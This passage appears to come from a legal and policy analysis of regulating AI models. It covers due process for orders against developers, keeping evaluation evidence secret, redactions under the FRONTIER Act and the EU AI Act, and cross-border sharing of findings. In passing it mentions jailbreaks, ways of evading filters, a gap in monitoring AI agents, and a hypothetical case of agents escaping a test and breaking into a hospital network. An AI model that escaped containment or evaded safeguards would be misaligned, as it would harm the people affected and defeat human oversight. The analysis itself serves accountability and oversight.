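A developer can also win by showing that officials acted from a bad motive, even if its model does not count as speech. In the Anthropic case, Lin found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising the department. In its own memo, the department listed Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust the company. An authority's file should be about the model, and officials who attack a developer on social media make their orders harder to defend.

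### Challenging an order when the government enforces it

Suppose a developer thinks an order is unlawful, ignores it and waits for the government to sue. Its argument would run:

1. Nobody should face punishment for disobeying an invalid order. American law often disagrees if the person could have challenged the order first. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a meat dealer faced prosecution for breaking wartime price limits. Congress had given sellers 60 days to contest the limits before a special court, and the Supreme Court held that the dealer could not contest them at the criminal trial.
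2. A court asked to enforce an agency's legal position must decide for itself whether the agency was right. *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case about junk faxes, made this the normal rule. But Congress can override it in clear words, and the FRONTIER Act does so for final orders.
3. The developer had no fair chance to go to court earlier. This premise is harder to answer. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court let defendants attack the deportation orders behind their prosecution, because they had been unable to get those orders reviewed.

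The bill is vulnerable on the third premise in two ways. Anyone who wilfully violates a provisional order could go to prison, yet the evidence for that order might never be reviewed if it lapses without a final order. An order also binds anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, such as a cloud company, but only the developer can ask the Secretary for a hearing. Congress could fix both problems by letting defendants dispute an order if they had no earlier chance to do so.

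The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers challenges to section 8 itself and to the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act. It does not clearly cover a complaint that the Secretary hid evidence in a particular case, though a court would probably hear that complaint anyway. As Lawfare explains, courts can hear constitutional claims under *Webster v. Doe* (1988) unless Congress clearly excludes them, and *Ralls* proceeded despite a statute that barred review of the president's decision.

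Court review may also come too late to help the developer. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation on 8 April 2026. The court expedited the case but still took more than five months to decide it. At that pace, a 90-day final order under the FRONTIER Act could expire before the court ruled. Courts can sometimes rule on an expired order if the same company is likely to face another, but such a ruling does little to make up for sales the company has already lost.

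### The same rights in EU law

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to treat people, including companies, impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. It includes the right to be heard before an adverse decision, to see one's file and to receive reasons for decisions.

Article 94 of the AI Act applies a rule from EU product safety law to developers of general-purpose models. The rule requires the Commission to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how to challenge it and by when. Before acting, the Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must hear the developer as soon as possible and then promptly review the measure.

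Access to the file can decide a case. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a rival, TNT, partly because a statistical model predicted higher prices. The Commission had changed the model after discussing it with UPS and never showed UPS the final version. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2019, but FedEx had already bought TNT. UPS had to prove only that it could have defended itself better, not that it would have won.

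The AI Office could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it shows a developer an analysis based on Fisher's exact test, with a p-value of 0.07, and the developer objects that the result is weak. If the Office then switches to a z-test, with a p-value of 0.04, it must show the developer the new analysis before relying on it.

The Commission investigates developers, decides their cases and sets their fines. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a similar arrangement in competition law because courts could fully review the fine. Individual officials must still be impartial. Alessandro Abate, who advises the AI Office on testing and sits on the scientific panel, should not take part in the Office's assessment of any alert he votes for.

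Under the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Commission can delegate clearly defined tasks to outsiders if it supervises them, but not decisions that involve broad discretion. In 2014 the Court of Justice applied the doctrine less strictly to an EU agency, allowing the agency to ban short selling in emergencies because the law tightly defined when it could act. Experts whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 can therefore test a model and report the result. But the Commission would be giving them a decision it has to make itself if it promised to withdraw any model they rated "unacceptable" and let them define the word.

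A developer has two months plus ten days to challenge a decision in the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It can challenge an Article 93 "request" in the same way. The order stays in force unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the developer must show serious harm that money could not repair, and lost sales alone rarely qualify. As in *Yakus*, a company that misses the deadline generally cannot dispute the decision later, when the Commission fines it for disobeying.

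### A checklist for judging a procedure

Small lapses do not make a procedure unfair. American courts disregard errors that did no harm, and EU courts ask whether the company could have defended itself better. With that in mind, a reader of any order against an AI model can ask:

- Did officials identify the exact model version, the alleged danger and the legal power before they decided? If they acted first, did they record a specific reason for the hurry?
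- Did the developer get the evaluator's protocol, logs and grading records, including results in its favour?
- Did it have enough time to check them, and could its own experts reanalyse the data?
- If officials changed their analysis after the reply, did they show the developer the new version?
- Did a public official decide how much danger was acceptable, or did the evaluator's rating settle it?
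- Had the person who judged the developer's reply stayed out of the investigation?
- Do the written reasons answer the developer's best objection, or only its weakest ones?
- Could everyone bound by the order contest it before facing a penalty?
- Could a judge examine the evidence while the order was still in force?

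## Keeping secrets while relying on them as evidence

A developer needs to see the evidence against its model, but some of that evidence is valuable or dangerous to anyone who reads it. An authority has to balance four interests:

- The developer's trade secrets, such as its training methods and the exact rules its filters apply. Rivals could copy them.
- Dangerous technical detail. A working jailbreak helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness, while accurate instructions for a weapon may help them indefinitely.
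- The integrity of tests. Contamination can ruin a test once its questions are out.
- The public's claim to know why the state acted. Without the reasons, outsiders cannot judge an order or a refusal to issue one.

In *IBIB* (2026), employees of the AI vendor Iterate.ai use private questions to rank eleven commercial systems, some of them competitors' products. Keeping the questions private protects the test, but *IBIB* acknowledges that readers cannot disprove results from a private test set.

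### What the evaluator's contract allows

An authority can weigh these interests only if it receives the finding. Developers often require evaluators with inside access to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and an NDA that covers everything the evaluator learns during the work also covers adverse findings. Evaluators with ordinary customer accounts may face restrictions too, because several providers' terms limit benchmarking, according to *IBIB*. Evaluators also depend on developers' goodwill, as Brundage and colleagues describe, and this can keep them quiet even when their contracts would let them speak.

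Some recent agreements give evaluators more freedom. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information. The public report did not need their approval, which some of METR's earlier agreements had required. But a company could leave the project without public notice, so readers cannot know whether any other company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact their non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

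*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms of METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. More generally, OpenAI says it supports evaluators in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

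Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. This is a better rule, although a developer could argue that almost any unfavourable finding is commercially sensitive.

Publishing a finding differs from reporting it to an authority. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report on its work inside Anthropic describes no formal route for escalating a concern if the company refuses to fix it. They want agreements to specify when an evaluator may go to the government, but accept that developers may refuse while these assessments are voluntary.

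For an evaluator to report a finding without breaking its contract, the contract should include:

1. A right to report to named authorities without the developer's consent. This should cover serious dangers as well as suspected breaches.
2. A right to answer subpoenas and other official demands. The evaluator can promise to warn the developer where the law allows, so that the developer can ask a court to protect its secrets.
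3. A way to preserve the evidence. If the evaluator may not take logs off the premises, a third party could hold a sealed copy.
4. A promise that the developer will not sue the evaluator or cut off its access for a report that follows the agreed procedure.

The law protects some disclosures that an evaluator's contract does not. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields individuals from trade secret claims if they report a suspected violation of law to an official in confidence. It does not expressly block claims for breach of contract, and it does not cover reports of lawful dangers. California's SB 53 protects reports of certain catastrophic dangers even when no law is broken, but only if they come from the developer's own safety employees. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors' staff and overrides NDAs, but it protects only reports of breaches of law. An outside evaluator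 that finds a dangerous but lawful model therefore depends mostly on its contract for protection.

### What a US agency may disclose

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. Those who break it can face a year in prison and lose their jobs, so an official who is unsure whether to publish information has a strong personal reason to withhold it. A company cannot sue under the Act itself, but *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) lets it ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information unlawfully.

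The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone obtain federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper wanted to know how much individual shops took in food stamps. Many lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold such data only if disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

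A developer's internal test results would usually qualify for withholding under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act if the agency promised secrecy to get them quickly. Results that CAISI, the federal testing centre, produces itself are harder to withhold under that exemption because the government did not obtain them from anyone. The agency could still withhold parts that reveal information the developer supplied.

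FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Navy could not use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold data about explosives stored at a base. To withhold a working jailbreak, an agency might have to classify it, show that it is part of law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone, or find another statute that protects it.

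Disclosure can also cost the government money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto objected to a pesticide law that let EPA disclose its safety data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so disclosing them can be a "taking" for which the Constitution requires compensation. The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

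- Before October 1972, the law made no promise of secrecy, so there was no taking.
- From then until the end of September 1978, it promised to protect data that the company had marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After that, it explained in advance what EPA could disclose. Monsanto submitted its data anyway to get permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

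Congress should therefore decide what it will publish before the first AI report arrives. But announcing a rule in advance does not always protect the government from a takings claim. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Boston held that a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette ingredients public was a taking, even though the companies knew about the law. A rule to publish only a model's dangers would be easier to defend than one that exposed how the developer trained it.

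### Chemical studies and bank examinations

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) generally does not let companies keep health and safety studies secret if the chemical is on the market. They can still protect details of how they make a chemical, or how much of it a mixture contains. Since 2016, companies have had to justify most other secrecy claims when they file them, and protection usually expires after ten years unless renewed.

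Because the studies are public, outside scientists can check whether EPA has understood them. But rivals may learn from work they did not pay for, and companies have a reason to avoid optional studies. Companies also dispute what the rule covers, as Inhance did when it sued EPA to keep its container tests private.

Bank supervision does nearly the opposite. The supervisor owns its examination reports and ratings, and a bank generally cannot publish even its own rating. FOIA has a separate exemption for these records. Because of this secrecy, banks can be more open with examiners, and a bad rating is less likely to cause a bank run.

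When findings are kept secret, outsiders learn about problems late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The public learned that number from the Federal Reserve's review after the collapse. Even in banking, however, supervisors must normally publish their formal enforcement orders.

The TSCA approach suits AI results better. A run can destroy a sound bank, but a model does not become more dangerous because customers leave. The best reason to keep a result about a model secret is that attackers could exploit a weakness, and this reason often disappears once the developer fixes it. Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's work at Anthropic, the company fixed a gap in its monitoring of AI agents within 24 hours of learning about it. An authority could publish the result promptly and withhold the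 method until the weakness is fixed, with a deadline so that the developer does not gain by delaying. Instructions for a weapon should stay secret much longer.

### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, has different secrecy rules for the yearly compliance audit and the assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO):

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
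|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality terms for the evaluator | May restrict note-taking, copying and removal of records | Must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect business secrets |
| Public version | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | The same |
| Permitted redactions | Those that protect trade secrets, safeguards, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or comply with the law | Much the same, plus privacy, but only as far as "reasonably necessary" |
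| Who gets the full report | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Under Secretary and Attorney General, on request |
| Review of disputed redactions | None specified | Under Secretary, within 30 days |
| Specific FOIA exemption | No | Yes |

For both reports, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal. These justifications will matter a lot because both lists allow redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A finding that a filter fails partly describes such a mechanism, so a developer could try to remove the whole finding. The Under Secretary may set standards for justifications, and should require the developer to leave the conclusion visible. "Two paragraphs on how to evade the filter, withheld until we repair it" is a useful justification, but "confidential safety information" is too vague to be useful.

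The bill gives the Attorney General the full IVO assessment but only a redacted compliance audit, even though the audit is more likely to prove a violation. The Attorney General could ask the Under Secretary for the full audit or demand it in a lawsuit, but it would be simpler for the bill to provide it.

If an official thinks a redaction in an IVO assessment is too broad, the Under Secretary can read the original privately and decide. Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and participating state attorneys general can ask for this review. The IVO cannot, although it knows what the developer removed. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary rejects a redaction, but the Attorney General could probably sue over the defective public version, since the penalty for breaking the publication rules is up to $1 million a day.

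The FOIA exemption covers the IVO's reports, summaries and supporting materials, and has no end date. It may also have a technical flaw, because the bill cites only section 552 as a whole. Since 2009, FOIA has required new laws that create exemptions to cite 552(b)(3), its paragraph on exemptions in other statutes. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York refused to apply a restriction on gun-tracing data partly because Congress had left out that citation. Congress's intent is much clearer in this bill, so a court might still apply the exemption, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the citation.

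The Secretary would have to publish final emergency orders and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish provisional ones. A model could therefore be unavailable for up to 45 days without an official public explanation, though congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days.

### Secrecy under the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect public security and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need and must delete the data when they no longer need it. The Commission should treat a possible court case as a continuing need, because it could otherwise delete the logs it needs to defend an order.

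Article 78 leaves authorities free to issue warnings. For AI systems such as chatbots, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) also requires market surveillance authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. An authority could therefore warn people that a chatbot's safeguards had failed without explaining how to defeat them.

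*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets more detailed rules for cases where the European Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can require anyone who claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document, supply a redacted version and describe what was removed. If they do not, it may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission plans to disclose information despite a secrecy claim, the owner has a week to object. After notifying the owner of its final decision, the Commission must wait at least a week before disclosing it.

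The developer gets every document that the preliminary findings mention, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the Commission's file without redactions, except for internal documents and some other confidential material. They may not pass on what they learn, even to the developer that hired them. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from them too.

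An evaluator that voluntarily supplies documents, such as a secret test, agrees that the Commission may give access to them under these terms. It should therefore mark its secrets clearly and prepare a redacted version in advance.

### Using secret evidence fairly

Courts and agencies have several ways to use evidence without publishing it:

- A summary describes the secret material. US law on classified evidence in criminal trials provides a good test for one, which is whether it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
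- A confidential annex holds the sensitive details, while the public part of the order gives the reasons. Officials may be tempted to move embarrassing facts into the annex too.
- A protective order limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. It can punish misuse, but nobody can make a reader forget a good idea.
- A judge can inspect the material alone. This works well for checking whether something is really secret, but less well for judging a technical dispute, because nobody is there to point out mistakes.
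- Outside lawyers and experts can read the material on the developer's behalf. They can challenge it properly, but they cannot ask the developer's engineers about the secret parts.

The Commerce Department already uses the last method in disputes over unfairly cheap imports, where one company's lawyers can read a rival's confidential costs under a protective order. The FRONTIER Act does not clearly provide for this in its emergency hearings. It requires the Secretary to give the developer "all information" behind an order, with no stated exception for an evaluator's secret questions. Congress should let the hearing officer restrict such material to outside lawyers and experts.

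In the hypothetical case, an authority could divide the evidence like this:

| Material | The public | The developer's staff | The developer's outside lawyers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result, its margin of error and the model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stand-in task, grading rules and logs | A general description | Once the evaluator has a replacement task | At once |
| How the developer's filters work | Only whether they stopped the novices | Yes | Yes |
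| Tests of a rival's model for comparison | A summary | A summary | Yes |
| The novices' names | No | No | Code numbers only; a judge can check the list |

The authority will need a replacement task to retest the model after the developer fixes it. If the developer has seen the only task, a better result could mean that the developer trained the model to refuse that task and little else. The evaluator should write two versions of the task, of comparable difficulty, before the trial. It can give the developer the first version when the case begins, so that the developer's engineers can rerun the trial, and keep the second for the retest.

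The developer may already know the first version. If the novices used the model on the developer's servers, the developer could have recorded their conversations and worked out the task from their questions. To prevent this, the Commission's rules let it order a developer to turn off logging during an official evaluation. The Commission must then keep complete logs itself, because the developer will have no copy to check them against.

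The authority can tell the public that 35% of untrained people completed a harmless version of a hazardous task with the model, compared with 15% without it, and that the filters did not stop them. It can also explain why it thinks the harmless version is a good guide to the real one, which is the weakest step in its case. If it can explain that step only in the confidential annex, the developer's outside experts must be able to read the explanation and respond to it.

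## Sharing findings between countries

Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical trial works in Singapore, the developer is in California, and the model is on sale in Germany. The logs are in Singapore, American officials can reach the developer's engineers and servers, and the European Commission can restrict sales in Germany. The authorities in each place may need evidence or powers that the others hold.

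Governments can warn officials abroad that something may be wrong, or share the test data so that those officials can check. They can also agree to recognise each other's results as valid, or obtain documents and testimony to help with each other's enforcement. Regulators of chemicals, securities and aircraft have done all of this for years.

### Chemicals: accept the study, make your own decision

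In 1981 the OECD adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD). Under the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to the OECD's test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, other members must accept the data for their own assessments. A regulator cannot demand a repeat just because the laboratory is abroad. But it can ask for other studies or reach a different conclusion about the risk, so one country may ban a pesticide while another allows it, even if both rely on the same rat study.

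The system depends on inspections. Each government inspects its own laboratories, and officials from other countries periodically check how well it does so. A regulator with doubts about a study can ask the laboratory's home country to audit it. Seven countries outside the OECD participate fully: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's chemicals work saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, up from about €177 million in its 2010 report. Both figures cover all of this work, of which Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) is a major part. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* also cites 32,702 fewer test animals.

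The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system avoids most arguments about secrecy because a company usually sends its own study to each regulator. For data that governments exchange directly, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council* lists items they should normally treat as non-confidential.

A similar agreement for AI would save a lot of work. If three countries each repeated the hypothetical trial with 146 novices, they would need 438 people. However, separate trials could expose a mistake that would affect every country if they shared one trial. AI evaluation also lacks the detailed test guidelines and government inspections of laboratories that made MAD possible.

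### Securities: evidence for an enforcement case

A share trader in one country can hide the profits in a bank in another. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) therefore created the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (MMoU) in 2002, and more than 120 regulators have signed it. They made 526 requests for information under it in 2006, and a decade later they were making more than 3,000 a year.

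A request works roughly like this:

1. The regulator describes the suspected violation, the evidence it wants and how it intends to use that evidence.
2. The regulator abroad collects the evidence with its own legal powers. It may not refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in its country.
3. The first regulator can use the evidence for the purposes in its request, including civil, administrative and criminal cases. It needs consent for most other uses.
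4. It keeps the material confidential except where the case requires disclosure. If someone else makes a legal demand for it, the regulator must warn its foreign counterpart and raise any available objections.

Regulators may not use domestic bank secrecy laws to block these exchanges, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. They can still refuse on grounds of essential national interest, or if prosecutors at home have already opened a case on the same facts. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but IOSCO checks that applicants have the legal power to help before letting them sign.

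An enhanced version from 2017 covers auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, and compelled interviews, as SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* explains. It has far fewer members than the original. When regulators from Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed it, they joined 27 others, according to The Asset.

The second step is the most useful for AI. In the hypothetical case, the Commission may want to question a former employee in California who remembers an unfavourable internal test. It can fine the developer for withholding documents, but it cannot make the former employee testify. An American authority might be able to, if it had a suitable investigative power and an agreement that let it use that power for a foreign case.

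Securities regulators help each other partly because each expects to need help later. This incentive is weaker in AI because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Kenya, for example, would often ask for evidence about a foreign model and rarely have any to give in return. It could offer other help, such as running tests in Kiswahili that the developer's home country has not run.

### Aviation: warnings and certificates

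Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires the country responsible for an aircraft's design to send important safety information to every country that has notified it of registering the aircraft. Each of those countries must either adopt the required action or assess the information and decide what to do.

The US and the EU go further by accepting each other's approvals for aircraft and parts under an aviation safety agreement that took effect in 2011. The agreement now also covers maintenance, pilot licences and flight simulators. Under *Annex 1 of the U.S.-EU Safety Agreement* (FAA), the FAA certifies American designs and EASA certifies European ones. The negotiators made the annexes as binding as the main agreement, according to a European Commission memorandum (2007).

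According to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*, the importing authority accepts some approvals without further technical review but can examine others, especially designs with new or unusual features. AJOT's *Aerospace pact lowers fees on U.S. companies* reports that as the two authorities cut duplicate checks, they agreed to lower EASA's fees for validating simple modifications to American products.

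Under the US-EU aviation safety agreement, officials generally need a manufacturer's consent to release its proprietary data. The agreement also provides for each side to help the other with investigations and enforcement, as far as its own law allows. Each side keeps its emergency powers, which is why the EU could ground the 737 MAX a day before the FAA did.

Recognition requires more trust than MAD because the importing country accepts a judgment about safety as well as the data. It would be premature for AI because no US authority certifies frontier models, so the EU has no American certificate to recognise. The AI Act lets the EU authorise foreign assessment bodies by international agreement, but only for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category from general-purpose models.

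### China and the audit inspectors

A country can also refuse access. Since 2002, US law has required any firm that audits a US-listed company to accept inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), even if the firm is abroad. More than 50 foreign jurisdictions allow these inspections, according to National Law Review's *PCAOB Signs Statement of Protocol*. China blocked full inspections for over a decade, citing its sovereignty and state secrets. It had signed the original IOSCO memorandum in 2007, but that memorandum does not mention audit papers.

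In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that year. Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022) explains that a company would lose its US listing under the act if the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, could not inspect its auditor for three consecutive years. In 2021 the PCAOB determined that China was obstructing its inspections, which put about 200 companies at risk of delisting.

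The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. According to PCAOB's *Fact Sheet*, it contained three promises:

- The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors would see complete working papers and could keep the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in an audit.

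China's securities regulator described the agreement differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. The PCAOB therefore tested the agreement before accepting that China had complied. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, and in December 2022 it announced that it had received complete access. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the access was possible only because of the leverage in the 2020 law, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*.

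The decision reset the three-year delisting clock, but the PCAOB statement, reprinted by Caproasia, warned that the board could reverse it at any time if China obstructed the board again. Gensler, then SEC chair, stressed that the decision concerned access, not the quality of the audits. The inspectors had found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and some of their staff a total of $7.9 million. By then Congress had shortened the delisting period from three years to two.

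This threat had some limits. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Leaving also put their audits beyond the inspectors' reach. Audit work can also move to uninspected firms. In December 2025, the PCAOB punished an American firm for violations that included failing to supervise an unregistered firm in China.

An AI authority could make a similar threat by barring developers from its market unless they give evaluators access. The threat would work best on a developer that earns a lot in that market by running its models on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights and earns little there could leave, and people could still download the model.

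The United States could also block access. Another order like the one that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026 could unintentionally stop a foreign institute's evaluation. An agreement should therefore give authorised foreign evaluators an exemption or a fast route to a licence.

### What exists for AI

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its current name in December 2025. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network has refocused on the science behind evaluations.

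Its members have run three joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the second, which checked how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not on the list of participants that UK AISI published.

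These exercises are meant to improve methods and could eventually produce the shared test guidelines that MAD relies on. But membership doesn't give an institute a right to another member's logs, and members have different aims. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI, the US testing centre, would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

The US and UK institutes work together more closely. In April 2024, their governments signed a memorandum on joint testing, shared research and staff exchanges. Later that year, the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with the developers' agreement. The memorandum does not set up a procedure like IOSCO's for obtaining evidence for an enforcement case.

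Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have an arrangement with those countries that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Act doesn't specify whether the recipient may use the information in enforcement, so the arrangement would have to specify this. Neither CAISI nor the UK institute is a regulator, so on a strict reading the Commission could not use this rule to send them confidential information. It could still send them a general warning without confidential details.

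In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act limits what CAISI's staff can share with other governments. The simplest solution is for the developer to consent to the disclosure. Companies often do this in merger cases by signing waivers that let American and European officials exchange confidential information. A developer might consent so that it isn't tested twice, but will probably refuse if it expects the result to support a fine.

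The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 may help with deception cases. It lets the FTC share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies and collect evidence for them when they investigate conduct similar to consumer fraud or deception. If a developer lied to American and European customers about its safeguards, the FTC could help a European authority. The Act would help much less with a finding that a model is dangerous when the developer has made no false claim. It will expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

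### The channel between the US and China

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, the US and Chinese governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for such incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

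The announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Bessent said the two countries would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

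The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that week. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That is separate from sharing findings about commercial models.

Even a bare warning could be valuable. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and a prompt call could prevent that mistake. But the channel may not cover an evaluator's finding that a model *could* do this, because no incident has happened yet.

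None of these arrangements gives a foreign authority a right to the evidence behind a finding about a dangerous model:

| Arrangement | What countries share | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| International network | Test methods and joint results | An authority can cite published results, but has no right to the logs |
| US–UK memorandum | Research, staff and joint tests | No procedure for it |
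| AI Act, Article 78 | Confidential information, after a confidentiality arrangement | Depends on the arrangement |
| US–China channel | Incident alerts | No published rule |

An authority that receives a finding informally can still use it as a lead. In the hypothetical case, the Commission could read the Singapore report, ask the developer for documents and then arrange its own trial. But that could take months, a delay that sharing was supposed to avoid.

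### What an AI agreement would need

The clauses below borrow from the older systems:

1. Warnings. The agreement should define what countries must report and how quickly. It should cover dangerous test results as well as incidents, and require a named office to acknowledge each warning and reply with its decision.
2. Common test standards. Members would accept results from evaluators that follow agreed methods and open their records to inspection, as chemical laboratories do.
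3. Evidence. The sender should provide the protocol, the logs and the exact model version. It should also help the recipient obtain documents and testimony, even if the developer has broken no law in the sender's country.
4. Permitted uses. The text should expressly allow a recipient to rely on the material for an order, a fine or a court case, unless the sender attaches a narrower condition at the start.
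5. Secrecy. The recipient should protect the material as carefully as the sender does and warn the sender of any legal demand for it. But the developer, or at least its outside lawyers and experts, must be able to see it.
6. Refusals. A country may refuse for a few listed reasons, such as national security, and should say which one applies.
7. Blocked access. Members should decide in advance what happens if a country keeps evaluators out, with a deadline and a clear test of what full access means.
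8. National decisions. Each country remains free to act sooner, or not at all.

An intelligence agency may share a finding with officials in another country on the condition that nobody else sees it. The officials could use the finding to decide what to investigate, but they would struggle to base a fine on it, because the developer has a right to answer the evidence. The agency should therefore prepare a version that the officials can disclose to the developer.

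Governments will object that such an agreement threatens their sovereignty. The Trump administration objects to EU fines on American companies and is unlikely to volunteer evidence for more of them. The eighth clause addresses only part of this objection, since American officials would still help build a foreign case against an American company. A realistic first agreement might allow recipients to use shared evidence for safety restrictions but require separate consent for fines. The public would get most of the protection, and the developer's home government would have less reason to refuse.

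The security objection to sharing findings is harder to answer. A rival state that reads a report on how a model finds flaws in power grids learns what the model can do and perhaps how to copy the method. Countries could limit this risk by sharing in stages, starting with only the model version, the type of danger and a temporary precaution, and adding the method once the developer has fixed the weakness. Close allies could share the method immediately. The US and China will probably not get beyond the first stage for some time. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that they start with limited technical information that does not reveal sensitive details.

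Developers will also fear that a foreign regulator could pass their secrets to a local competitor. This fear is reasonable, especially where the state owns or favours a competitor. The best protection is to send the regulator less information. To check the hypothetical trial, a foreign authority needs the novices' logs and the digital fingerprint that identifies the model, but not the weights or the training data. If it wants to rerun the test, it can do so on the developer's own servers, with logging turned off. Named inspectors could read internal documents on the developer's premises and take away only what the case requires. American and Chinese inspectors may never get that access in each other's countries, but British, Japanese and European inspectors might.
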